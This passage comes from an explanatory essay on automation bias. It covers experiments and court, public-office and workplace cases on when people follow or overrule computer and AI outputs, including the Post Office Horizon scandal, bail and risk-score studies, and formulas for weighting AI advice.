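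The last of these is the hardest to classify. In their 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" cues that were not there. Gadala describes pilots and students who shut down an engine on the aid's advice and later recalled some sign of a fire in the instruments, although the instruments had shown none. Inattention might produce these false memories, but so might believing the computer and seeing what one expected to see.

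Manzey and colleagues also found that an aid's failures affected people more than its successes did. The theory of perfect automation predicts this, but so does ordinary learning. Suppose a person cannot tell whether an aid is right 99% or 80% of the time. A correct answer is only 1.24 times as likely from a 99% aid as from an 80% aid, but an error is 20 times as likely from the 80% aid. So even someone who doesn't assume machines are perfect should learn much more from an error than from a correct answer.

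### The cost of disagreeing

People can also make many errors with the contrary information right in front of them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had actually written the AI's suggestions themselves. Each screen showed one suggested figure, such as a company's emissions in 2020, with the table it supposedly came from and the rules for reading it, and the participant had to say whether the figure was correct.

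Each participant checked ten tables. Beck and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to enter the right figure whenever they called one incorrect. The researchers also randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% of participants could earn a bonus. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

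Participants who had to enter a correction rejected fewer wrong suggestions, as the effort theory predicts, but also fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the requirement made no significant difference to accuracy in a statistical model that adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics. The extra work apparently made people less willing to disagree with the computer. Checking took no more effort than before, since anyone could still compare the figure with the table, so the result applies best to workplaces where overriding a computer means filling in a form.

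The bonus made no meaningful difference. It averaged 7.5 pence per person (£0.75 for one participant in ten) on top of a £1.95 fee, and people may already have been trying their best. In the puzzle experiment with a faulty chatbot, participants who received payment and feedback for each answer did much better than those who received neither, so incentives can work when they are large and immediate enough.

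Starting with three wrong suggestions in a row also had no clear effect on the next seven answers. This counts against the theory that people follow computers because they expect them to be perfect, since three failures should have ended that expectation. But participants had to spot the failures themselves, and some were hard to spot.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation on seven-point scales. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, even after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. This is the experiment's best evidence for the belief theory, and it fits the face-judgement study, where people who rejected hostile statements about AI did worse with guidance from AI.

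Beck and colleagues say that sceptics detected errors more reliably. But they also rejected more of the correct suggestions, and the scoring favoured people who rejected a lot. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so someone who rejected everything without looking would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted everything 43%. If a person became ten percentage points more likely to reject any suggestion, right or wrong, their accuracy would rise by about 1.4 points. With an AI that was right nine times out of ten, the same change would lower it by eight points. Sceptics may also have been better at spotting errors, but their advantage would probably shrink or reverse with a more accurate system.

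The link with attitudes is also only a correlation, and the experiment had no group that received suggestions from a human. People who view AI generously may be generous about anyone's work.

The kind of error affected accuracy far more than any of the experimental changes did. Participants caught 82% of errors with garbled digits and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. On one table where the AI's figure was correct but looked wrong to a layperson, accuracy fell to 21%. People who don't understand the rules can't use a table that contradicts the AI, even when it is in front of them, and none of the four theories covers this.

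### What people expect of machines

Sundar and Kim (2019) provide more direct evidence for the machine heuristic. In their airline booking experiment with 160 people, users were more likely to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. People who already had a stronger belief that machines are secure and trustworthy disclosed more than others to the machine, but not to the human. The belief therefore predicted how people behaved towards machines, not just how trusting they were in general. *Bias in the Loop* lacks this comparison. However, someone who trusts a machine not to steal a card number may not trust it to diagnose an engine fire correctly.

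Some of the beliefs behind the heuristic are unflattering to machines. In *Machine heuristic*, Yang and Sundar (2024) developed a seven-item scale to measure it, and the descriptions of machines they drew on included "expert", "efficient" and "fair", but also "rigid" and "superfluous".

*Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates* (English, Denison and Friedman, 2022) found a similar mixture in what people expect of machine judges. In six experiments, 2,664 Americans predicted how a human judge and an autonomous computer would decide a case. In one version, a bus had killed a woman's dog. The evidence against the Blue Bus Company was either that it ran 85% of the buses in the area or that a witness who was right 85% of the time had seen a blue bus.

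Participants consistently expected the computer to convict more readily. In the second experiment, they rated the likelihood of a conviction at 5.30 out of 7 for the computer and 4.61 for a human judge. Participants who imagined deciding the case themselves gave 4.36. Another case concerned a taxi company that might deserve a reward for taking an injured woman to hospital. People again expected the computer to act more readily on the evidence, but the gap between the judges was smaller than for punishment (0.50 points compared with 0.88).

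People also expected a human judge to give the witness more weight than the statistic. Participants who only read about the judges expected the computer to weigh the two equally. Those who also saw cartoon pictures of the judges expected the computer to give the witness more weight too, perhaps because the cartoon made the computer seem more human.

English and colleagues suggest that people think computers cannot feel doubt. If so, people may regard a machine as consistent and still not want it to judge them. These experiments asked participants to make predictions about the judges, not to say whether they would accept the verdicts, but English and colleagues think such expectations could contribute to algorithm aversion. Believing that machines are objective may therefore make people more likely to follow a computer's answer in one case and less likely in another.

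### Who feels responsible

There is less evidence on responsibility. Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this did not significantly change how they performed. Pilots who felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had done, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. It is unclear whether feeling accountable caused this, since a careful pilot may both check more and feel more responsible.

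Skitka's monitoring study has the same difficulty. Students who said they offloaded responsibility to the aid tended to follow its wrong instructions more often (a correlation of 0.66), but so did students who said it made their responses more accurate (0.59). They answered these questions after the session, so those who had relied on the aid may simply have been describing what they had done. Their belief that it improved their accuracy was also correct on average.

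### How much each theory explains

Attention and effort together probably account for most of the errors people make while busy with something else. They are hard to separate, because someone who doesn't look because of another task behaves just like someone who thinks looking isn't worth the trouble. To separate them, researchers would have to vary how much effort checking takes and how serious an error would be, while keeping the workload the same.

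Neither theory works as well for the radiologists who adopted wrong scores for mammograms, because they had the image in front of them and no other task to do. Gadala cites a review by Lyell and colleagues that found automation bias in other single-task settings too, especially in healthcare. Uncertainty explains these cases better. According to Gadala, people accept a decision aid's advice more often when they are less sure of their own answer. One radiologist, thinking aloud about a case they might otherwise not have recalled, said that "seeing the prompt I'll probably recall" the patient. A radiologist in this position has looked at the evidence, found it ambiguous and let the advice settle the decision, as a colleague's opinion might have done. The inexperienced radiologists, who presumably had the most doubts, also followed wrong suggestions most often.

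A special belief in computers seems to explain the least on average. When the evidence was evenly balanced, it led some of Skitka's students to side with the computer, but others sided against it. It may also help explain why people who are enthusiastic about AI miss more of its errors. Laboratory experiments are least able to test the responsibility theory, because a student who shuts down the wrong engine in a simulation will not face an inquiry.

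## Evidence from courts, public offices and workplaces

A British public inquiry has examined what can happen when an organisation insists that its computer is right. From 1999, the Post Office ran its branch accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. If the cash in a branch fell short of Horizon's figure, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, and often prosecuted. More than 900 subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted between 1999 and 2015, according to *Post Office Horizon scandal report volume one* (2025), a response to the inquiry by BCS, the professional body for computing.

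Much of the money reported missing had never existed. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Final Report Volume 1* (2025) concludes that bugs in both the original system and its successor, Horizon Online, produced illusory gains and losses in branch accounts, and that some Fujitsu and Post Office employees knew this.

Many subpostmasters disputed Horizon's figures, and some people inside the organisations that vouched for the system knew about its errors, so this isn't a simple case of people believing a computer too readily. Courts accepted the figures for so long partly because of a rule of evidence.

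### From proving that a computer worked to presuming it

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out how the rule on computer evidence changed. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could not accept a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been operating properly at the relevant time, or that any faults could not have affected the document's accuracy. The party also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate.

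In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. It argued that the section missed the main causes of inaccurate computer evidence and was becoming harder to comply with as systems grew more complex. It also accepted the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or come from someone entering wrong data. Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not.

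A defendant need only show that the software may not have been working correctly, and the burden then shifts back to the prosecution to prove that it was. Even this was hard for subpostmasters, because Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's errors and they could see only that the figures didn't match. To ask for the right records, the defence had to explain what it was looking for, which was difficult without having seen them. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* cites, as further obstacles, the cost of a technical challenge and a lack of technical knowledge among everyone involved, including judges.

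Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, argued that the law cannot sustain a presumption that computer programs are reliable, because every program has bugs. In the same speech, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill*, he said that Fujitsu had an office that altered subpostmasters' balances, and that the subpostmasters could not have seen this from their branches.

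He infers unreliability from bugs too quickly, because a program with bugs can still be right nearly all the time. But a computer that is nearly always right can still be poor evidence in the cases that reach court. Suppose software keeps 10,000 branch accounts. Each month it reports a false shortfall in five of them, while dishonest subpostmasters cause a real shortfall in another five. The software is correct for 99.95% of the accounts, but prosecutors look only at the ten shortfalls, and half of those are false. A presumption based on how computers usually perform doesn't account for this selection.

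### Was the presumption to blame?

The Ministry of Justice has replied to critics that the Post Office's failures to investigate and to disclose evidence, not the presumption, caused the wrongful convictions. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021) gives this reply some support. The court quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had not properly investigated whether Horizon was reliable and had not told defendants what it knew about the system's problems. With full disclosure, many defendants could have rebutted the presumption.

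The two explanations are compatible, though. If prosecutors must prove that a system worked, they have to look at its error records or find someone who has. They have less reason to look if they can presume it worked, and this most benefits an organisation that would rather not know. The presumption made the Post Office's withholding more effective, even though it did not cause it.

Section 69 alone would probably not have prevented the Post Office scandal. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords held that a store detective who knew how the shop's tills worked could give the necessary evidence that they had been working properly, so no computer expert was needed. By that standard, evidence from a Post Office witness who had seen Horizon run for years without apparent trouble might have been enough.

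An older accounting program, Capture, offers something closer to a test of section 69, because Post Office branches used it in the 1990s, while that rule was still in force. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) quotes Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, describing Capture as a faulty program that ran from corrupted floppy disks. He said there were fewer than 30 Capture cases to review. In March 2026 the first was going to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it. Section 69 evidently did not stop these prosecutions, although they don't show how many others it may have prevented.

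Beamish also described judges who would not consider that a computer might be wrong. One subpostmistress, June Tooby, argued in her defence that Capture was wrong and explained why. Beamish, who had read the transcripts, said the judge dismissed her argument without considering it. This is the closest the Post Office cases come to direct evidence of excessive belief in a computer. But it is a campaigner's reading of selected cases, and a judge who disbelieved Tooby might have been just as dismissive if she had blamed a human bookkeeper.

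### The presumption in 2026

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. It wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. The reform would cover Horizon's accounts, automated fraud detection and reports compiled from hospital staff's handheld devices. It would exclude text messages, digital photographs, breathalyser readouts and data extracted from phones.

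The breathalyser is an odd item on the second list because it measures something in a person's breath and calculates a result, rather than recording a number that already exists. A court then uses that result to decide whether the person committed an offence. A more likely reason for leaving it out is the volume of cases, since the Ministry points out that computer evidence is common in driving cases, which courts handle in large numbers.

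The Ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses "in due course", but some members of the House of Lords did not want to wait. On 11 February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed amending the Victims and Courts Bill to bring back section 69, arguing that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some criminal cases (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*).

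Ministers had rejected similar proposals before. Baroness Kidron compared their reasons in a speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). In April 2024 a Conservative minister said that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so a change could impede prosecutors. That December a Labour minister made nearly the same objection. Kidron replied that if computer evidence is so pervasive, it is all the more important that the law should allow it to be questioned.

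Both points have merit. A shoplifting case may depend on a till receipt, a time-stamped video and a custody record, and a prosecutor who had to prove that every device was working would have little time for anything else. This practical reason for the presumption doesn't require anyone to believe that computers are infallible. It supports presuming that routine, undisputed output is correct, but it is much weaker when the output is the main evidence that a crime took place at all, as in many of the Horizon cases.

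The minister, Baroness Levitt, blamed the delay on a lack of "bandwidth" and asked the peers to leave the matter with her. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment and brought the issue back on 10 March. By then, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom and Baroness Chakrabarti* (2026), Arbuthnot had the impression that Levitt would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases, rather than the Bill. He accepted that this might be right but noted that it would leave the presumption in place. Kidron called it a "quick fix".

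Arbuthnot also passed on some comparisons from Levitt. In France, digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered. German systems must meet formal test protocols before a court can rely on their output, and India requires authentication through a strict statutory process. He pointed out that criminal justice still functioned in those countries. This broadly answers the objection that stricter rules are unworkable, but it doesn't show that those countries convict fewer innocent people on bad computer evidence.

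The Bill became the Victims and Courts Act 2026 on 29 April (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Act 2026*, 2026), without restoring section 69. Two days later the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee took up the subject. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* mention the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked correctly. The committee approved narrower changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate.

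Those changes are meant to improve compliance with sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 covers business records. Section 129 requires proof that any information a person supplied was accurate if a machine's output depends on it. In a Horizon case, this could mean proving that branch staff had entered the right takings, but it would not mean proving that the software had added them up correctly, which was the point in dispute.

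Even these changes were not in the next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which came into force on 5 October. Those amendments left the part of the rules on hearsay evidence unchanged, so the presumption still stands in England and Wales.

### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

In American federal courts, by contrast, a party that offers the output of a process or system generally has to produce some evidence that the process or system gives accurate results, although a written certificate from a qualified person can be enough. The current argument is about AI systems that do the work of an expert witness.

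In federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's opinion to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. A party might avoid these tests by submitting a program's output without calling an expert. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the drafting committee's example of a malpractice case in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a doctor missed something. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same four tests to such output, except when it comes from simple instruments such as thermometers and scales.

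The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed. The committee received more than 70 written comments, many of them unfavourable, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that courts would demand expert-style proof for location data and surveillance footage that they now admit routinely. Other critics expected the cost of technical experts to favour richer parties. The Department of Justice thought that Rule 702 already covered the problem and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs.

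Some commentators instead complained that the rule was too narrow. It would apply only when a party admits that a machine generated the evidence, so it would not cover a deepfake that someone presents as a genuine recording.

In June 2026 the committee that supervises the rules sent proposed Rule 707 back for further study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the Advisory Committee scheduled a conference with technical experts for 15 October. The rule is not in force, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away.

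The mock-jury experiments found little sign that jurors are in awe of computers, but the case for the rule doesn't depend on such awe. Lawyers can't question a report about doubtful data or a leap in reasoning the way they could question an expert, so even a jury with balanced views about computers would struggle to decide how much weight the report deserves.

### How often officials agree with a score

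Courts rarely record how much a judge or jury relied on a particular piece of computer evidence, but public offices that use risk scores often record whether an official followed the score. Some rates of agreement are very high.

From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) found that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The reasons included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. These reasons match the theories of effort, responsibility and belief, but the rate of agreement alone cannot show how much each contributed. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of its legal basis.

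Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. Officers answer a set questionnaire, the system calculates a risk level, and the officers can raise it. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas Foundation, 2022) reports that officers keep the calculated level in about 95% of cases.

In 2024 the New York Times reported on a judicial review of 98 women killed by partners or former partners. VioGén had rated 55 of them at low or negligible risk. According to the same report, 83% of active cases were in those two categories. If the two sets of cases are comparable, the 17% of women with higher ratings accounted for 44% of the deaths, and their risk of being killed was nearly four times that of the others. The score was informative, but it missed more than half of the women who died. Whether officers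 should have overruled it in those 55 cases depends on what they knew at the time, which these figures don't show.

A 95% rate of agreement can arise in several ways without blind obedience. Some agreement would occur by chance. Suppose that officers and a computer each rated 83% of women as low risk and the rest as high, independently of each other. Both ratings would be low in 69% of cases and high in 3%, so they would agree 72% of the time. Officers also enter the answers that VioGén scores. An officer who is alarmed by what a woman says will probably record alarming answers, so the score already reflects some of the officer's judgement. In Poland, a clerk who disagreed with the likely result could have done something similar by choosing how to record an answer before the software produced a profile, and a table of overrides would not include that disagreement.

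To tell how much a score influences officials, we need to know how often they would have reached the same decision without it. An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, made this comparison for bail decisions. A widely used risk assessment recommended either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return to court. The researchers calculated a recommendation in 1,891 cases but showed it to the judge in only about half, chosen at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 76% of the cases where the judge saw it and about 70% of the cases where the judge did not.

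The judge agreed with the computer three times out of four, but most of that agreement had nothing to do with deference, because seeing the recommendation changed the rate of agreement by only about six percentage points. The true influence could be somewhat larger, since a recommendation might push some decisions towards it and others away, and these effects would partly cancel out.

### Whether overruling the score helps

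A proven shift towards the computer's advice could make decisions better or worse. Neither was evident in Dane County, where the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the algorithm's recommendations automatically would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, partly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

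*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reached a less favourable conclusion about judges in another American court system. It found that 90% of the judges made worse bail decisions when they overrode an algorithm than it would have made. Most of that 90% did no better than if they had picked cases to override at random, while the other 10% beat the algorithm. Nobody finds out whether a person held in jail would have offended if released, so the study relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release many more people than others.

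So most of these judges would have been more accurate if they had deferred more to the algorithm. The results may differ from Dane County's because of the algorithms, the judges or the measure of a good decision, and two places are too few to say which. Judges also have duties besides accuracy. A judge may release a father who is a slightly worse risk because his children would otherwise go into care, and this would count as a mistake if decisions were measured only by predicted misconduct.

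Officials have also overridden a computer for good reason. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a risk score from 1 to 20 before they decide whether to recommend an investigation. After the system's launch in 2016, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores. Staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

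This is the opposite of automation bias, and it happened in real cases, under the pressure of work. The screeners took some account of the scores, since their decisions changed after the system arrived, but they did not follow them routinely. The Associated Press reported in 2022, in *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had found that the county's screeners disagreed with the scores about a third of the time.

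The result has limits. De-Arteaga and colleagues could tell that a score differed from what the model should have produced, but a correct score can still be a bad guide to what a particular family needs. Screeners were also well placed to catch the error this fault produced, because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history. A low score for a family with a long record of serious reports would have looked strange. Screeners might not notice an error built into the model itself, such as a tendency to overrate the risk in poor families who have had more contact with public services. The people who checked an AI's emissions figures likewise had most trouble with the less obvious errors.

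Together, these studies don't support a general rule that officials should agree with scores less often. The Allegheny screeners had useful information that the faulty scores lacked, while most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied apparently had no such information or didn't use it well. Both groups disagreed with a computer, and only the outcomes show whether doing so helped.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

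Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Employees hired after the firms adopted the test stayed in the job about 15% longer. Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired employees who left sooner.

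If those managers had made exceptions because they noticed something good about an applicant, their employees should have stayed longer. The result suggests that many were acting on bias or misplaced confidence. But length of employment is a narrow measure, and a manager might reasonably choose someone who works better but leaves earlier. Hoffman and colleagues checked output per hour for some of the workers and found no sign of this trade-off.

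This is under-reliance, in the kind of routine decision where a simple test does well and a manager's intuition adds little. The test had also been validated for that job, whereas most people who now use AI at work ask a general-purpose chatbot for a summary, a draft or a piece of code, and no one has measured its accuracy on their particular task.

### What people report about checking AI output

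Surveys suggest that many people use such output without checking it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

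These percentages are hard to convert into a rate of over-reliance. People can truthfully answer yes whether they accepted a rewritten email that may have needed no checking or recklessly accepted a drug dose without checking it. The 66% does not show how much of respondents' AI use went unchecked or how often the output was wrong. The 56% is a better sign of harm, but there is no comparison figure for other sources of error, and most employees have probably also made mistakes because of a colleague or a search engine.

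Self-reports also miss the errors that matter most for automation bias. People who pass on a wrong figure without noticing can't report it, so the most trusting users may report the fewest errors, while careful users may report several because they check and find them. Embarrassment may also keep people from telling a researcher that they don't read what they send to clients.

A smaller survey, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), collected 936 examples of tasks done with AI from 319 office and professional workers. They reported thinking less critically on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI, and more critically where they had confidence in their own ability.

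This fits the belief theory, but the cause could run either way. High confidence may make people careless, or people may have checked the AI's work on a type of task many times, found it sound, and sensibly stopped. Easy tasks would also produce this correlation, because an AI is more likely to get them right and they need less thought. The survey measured the effort people remembered making and did not test whether the finished work was worse.

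### Polished documents in Anthropic's usage data

Records of actual behaviour avoid some of these problems. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January for its *AI Fluency Index*. An automated system checked them for 11 behaviours that indicate skilled use, such as giving examples, asking for revisions or questioning the AI's reasoning. In about 12% of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, Anthropic's term for a separate piece of finished-looking work such as a document, an app or a block of code.

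People who got an artifact gave better instructions and checked less. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely than others to make their goal clear and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

If people are less critical of a document because it looks neat, this would be a modern form of believability bias, with layout and finish having the effect that print-out paper may have had on some students in 1976. Laziness also does not easily explain the drop in checking, since the same people had put more effort into their instructions.

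Yet the comparison is between conversations about different things. Someone who asks for a web page has fewer facts to question than someone who asks about a medical symptom. Better instructions may also have produced better work, with less in it to challenge. And Anthropic can see only the conversation. A programmer who gets a block of code will often run it, and a manager who gets a report may download it and correct it by hand, or send it to a colleague who does. In both cases someone checks the work, but the user would appear in the data as a person who asked no questions.

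Anthropic also did not measure whether the artifacts contained errors that users should have caught. A medium-sized experiment with a few planted mistakes could test whether polish itself makes people less critical, if it also tracked what participants did with the draft after the conversation ended.

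## Calculating how much weight an AI output deserves

A manager who sends out an AI's report without questioning it may be careless, or may have judged correctly that the report is more reliable than any check the manager could make. To tell which, we need to know how much weight the report deserved. For numerical estimates, we can calculate that weight with a statistical formula. The result is on the same scale as the weight of advice, where 0 means keeping one's own figure and 1 means adopting the AI's.

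### Two estimates of the same number

Suppose the pharmacist and an AI each forecast how many vials the wards will use next month. Her forecasts are typically out by 10 vials and the AI's by 5. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, so a month in which she guesses too high says nothing about whether the AI will. She combines the two forecasts like this, where w is the AI's weight:

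combined forecast = w × AI's forecast + (1 − w) × her forecast

Statisticians measure accuracy by the average squared error, or error variance, which is 10² = 100 for her and 5² = 25 for the AI. When errors are independent, the variances simply add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

combined variance = w² × 25 + (1 − w)² × 100

This is 100 if she ignores the AI and 25 if she copies it, but it is lower still at some weights in between. It reaches its minimum where a little more weight on the AI would add exactly as much error from the AI as it removed from her, which happens when w × 25 = (1 − w) × 100. Solving for w gives the general rule:

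w = human variance ÷ (human variance + AI variance)

Here the AI's weight is 100 ÷ 125 = 0.8. If she forecasts 100 vials and the AI forecasts 110, she should settle on 108. The variance of the combined forecast is 0.64 × 25 + 0.04 × 100 = 20, so its typical error is √20, or about 4.5 vials. That is slightly better than the AI's typical error of 5 vials, even though hers is 10.

The rule also accounts for the ideal weights that Logg and colleagues used. A stranger's guess has about the same variance as one's own, so its weight is 0.5. An average of 314 independent guesses has 1/314 of that variance, so its weight is 314/315, or almost 1.

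Independence is a strong assumption. If the pharmacist and the AI both work from last year's records, an unexpected flu outbreak will make both their estimates wrong. Suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always rise and fall together. The formula then needs a term for the error they share, which is the correlation multiplied by the two typical errors, or 0.5 × 10 × 5 = 25.

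w = (human variance − shared error) ÷ (human variance + AI variance − 2 × shared error)

This gives (100 − 25) ÷ (100 + 25 − 50) = 1, so the pharmacist should now adopt the AI's forecast outright. Her own forecast is as accurate as before, but it adds nothing to the AI's. With a higher correlation, the formula gives a weight above 1, which means she should move past the AI's figure, further from her own. Few people would know the correlation well enough to risk that.

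Averaging also assumes that errors vary smoothly, but a stock table is usually exactly right and occasionally far off, as with the swapped digits. If the pharmacist remembers 100 vials and the table shows 140, a weight of 0.8 on the table gives 132, which is wrong whether the table is right or not. If her memory and the table had independent errors, typically of 10 and 5 vials, they would differ by 40 or more only about once in 3,000 cases. A gap that large suggests that something has gone wrong, and she should find out what before she orders anything.

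### Yes-or-no questions

A person can't average a yes and a no, so when they disagree with an AI, they have to choose which answer to follow. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The AI is right and the person wrong in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. They therefore disagree in 34% of cases, and the AI is right in 27 ÷ 34, or about 79%, of those.

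If the AI is right only 75% of the time, the two figures are 22.5% and 17.5%, and the AI is right in 56% of disagreements. A person who always deferred to the AI would still do slightly better than one who never did.

A person who knows nothing about a case beyond these averages does best by always siding with the more accurate party. With the 90% AI, that means copying it and being right 90% of the time. The person can improve on this only by recognising cases where their own answer is unusually reliable. On questions where they are right 95% of the time and the AI is still right 90%, the person is right in about two thirds of disagreements and should overrule it.

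These calculations assume the AI is equally reliable whether it answers yes or no. That assumption often fails for rare events, as it did for the shortfalls in the branch accounts example.

### When a check is worth its cost

People can often do better than choose between the two answers, because they can look up the truth. This takes time, so the rule is to check when

chance of error × loss the check would avoid > cost of the check

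Suppose six of the 100 figures in the stock table are wrong, and checking one takes three minutes of the pharmacist's time, which costs £2. A check is worthwhile if it would avoid a loss of more than £2 ÷ 0.06, or about £33. If she ordered 36 vials too many of a drug that costs £10 a vial and they expired, the hospital would lose £360. The expected loss is 0.06 × £360 = £21.60, so she should check the figure. For saline at 20p a vial, the expected loss is about 43p, so she should accept the figure without checking.

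The loss avoided depends on how good the check is. If the ward records reveal only half the errors, the expected benefit for the expensive drug falls to £10.80, which still justifies the check. The check has no value if she would order the same amount whatever the records showed.

She should also use the chance that the particular figure in front of her is wrong, rather than the 6% average. That chance is far higher for a figure of 140 that clashes with her memory, and even the saline might then be worth a three-minute check. A figure that agrees with her memory is less likely than average to be wrong, unless she remembers it from last month's copy of the same table.

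### Why average accuracy can mislead

Anyone applying these rules to a chatbot will look for a number to use, and the published numbers are easy to misread. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 open-answer questions on subjects including law, health and business. A model can decline to answer, and the firm scores its knowledge separately from its readiness to guess.

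The firm calls the second score the hallucination rate, and it varies widely among leading models. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put it at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% rate measures how often it guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Because it leaves out the questions the model got right, the share of all questions it answered wrongly is below 59%. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra.

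The published scores for Claude Fable 5.2 show the difference. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong) of 67, so it got about 12% wrong and gave no full answer to the other 9%. Its guessing rate is therefore 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%, although only about 12% of its responses were wrong.

The table adds two models from the test's first version, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*, and two invented models with low guessing rates. Only the last column matters to a person who has already received an answer.

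| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | No full answer | Guessing rate | Share of full answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 44% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 87% |
| Invented: cautious, fairly well informed | 50 | 2 | 48 | 4% | 96% |
| Invented: cautious, poorly informed | 12 | 7 | 81 | 8% | 63% |

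A low guessing rate does not by itself make a model's answers trustworthy. The poorly informed model in the last row seldom guesses, but it knows so little that more than a third of its answers are wrong guesses. Answers from the model that guesses 4% of the time deserve more trust than Claude Fable 5.2's, but that model gives no answer nearly half the time. Which model is more useful depends on whether the user can find the answer elsewhere.

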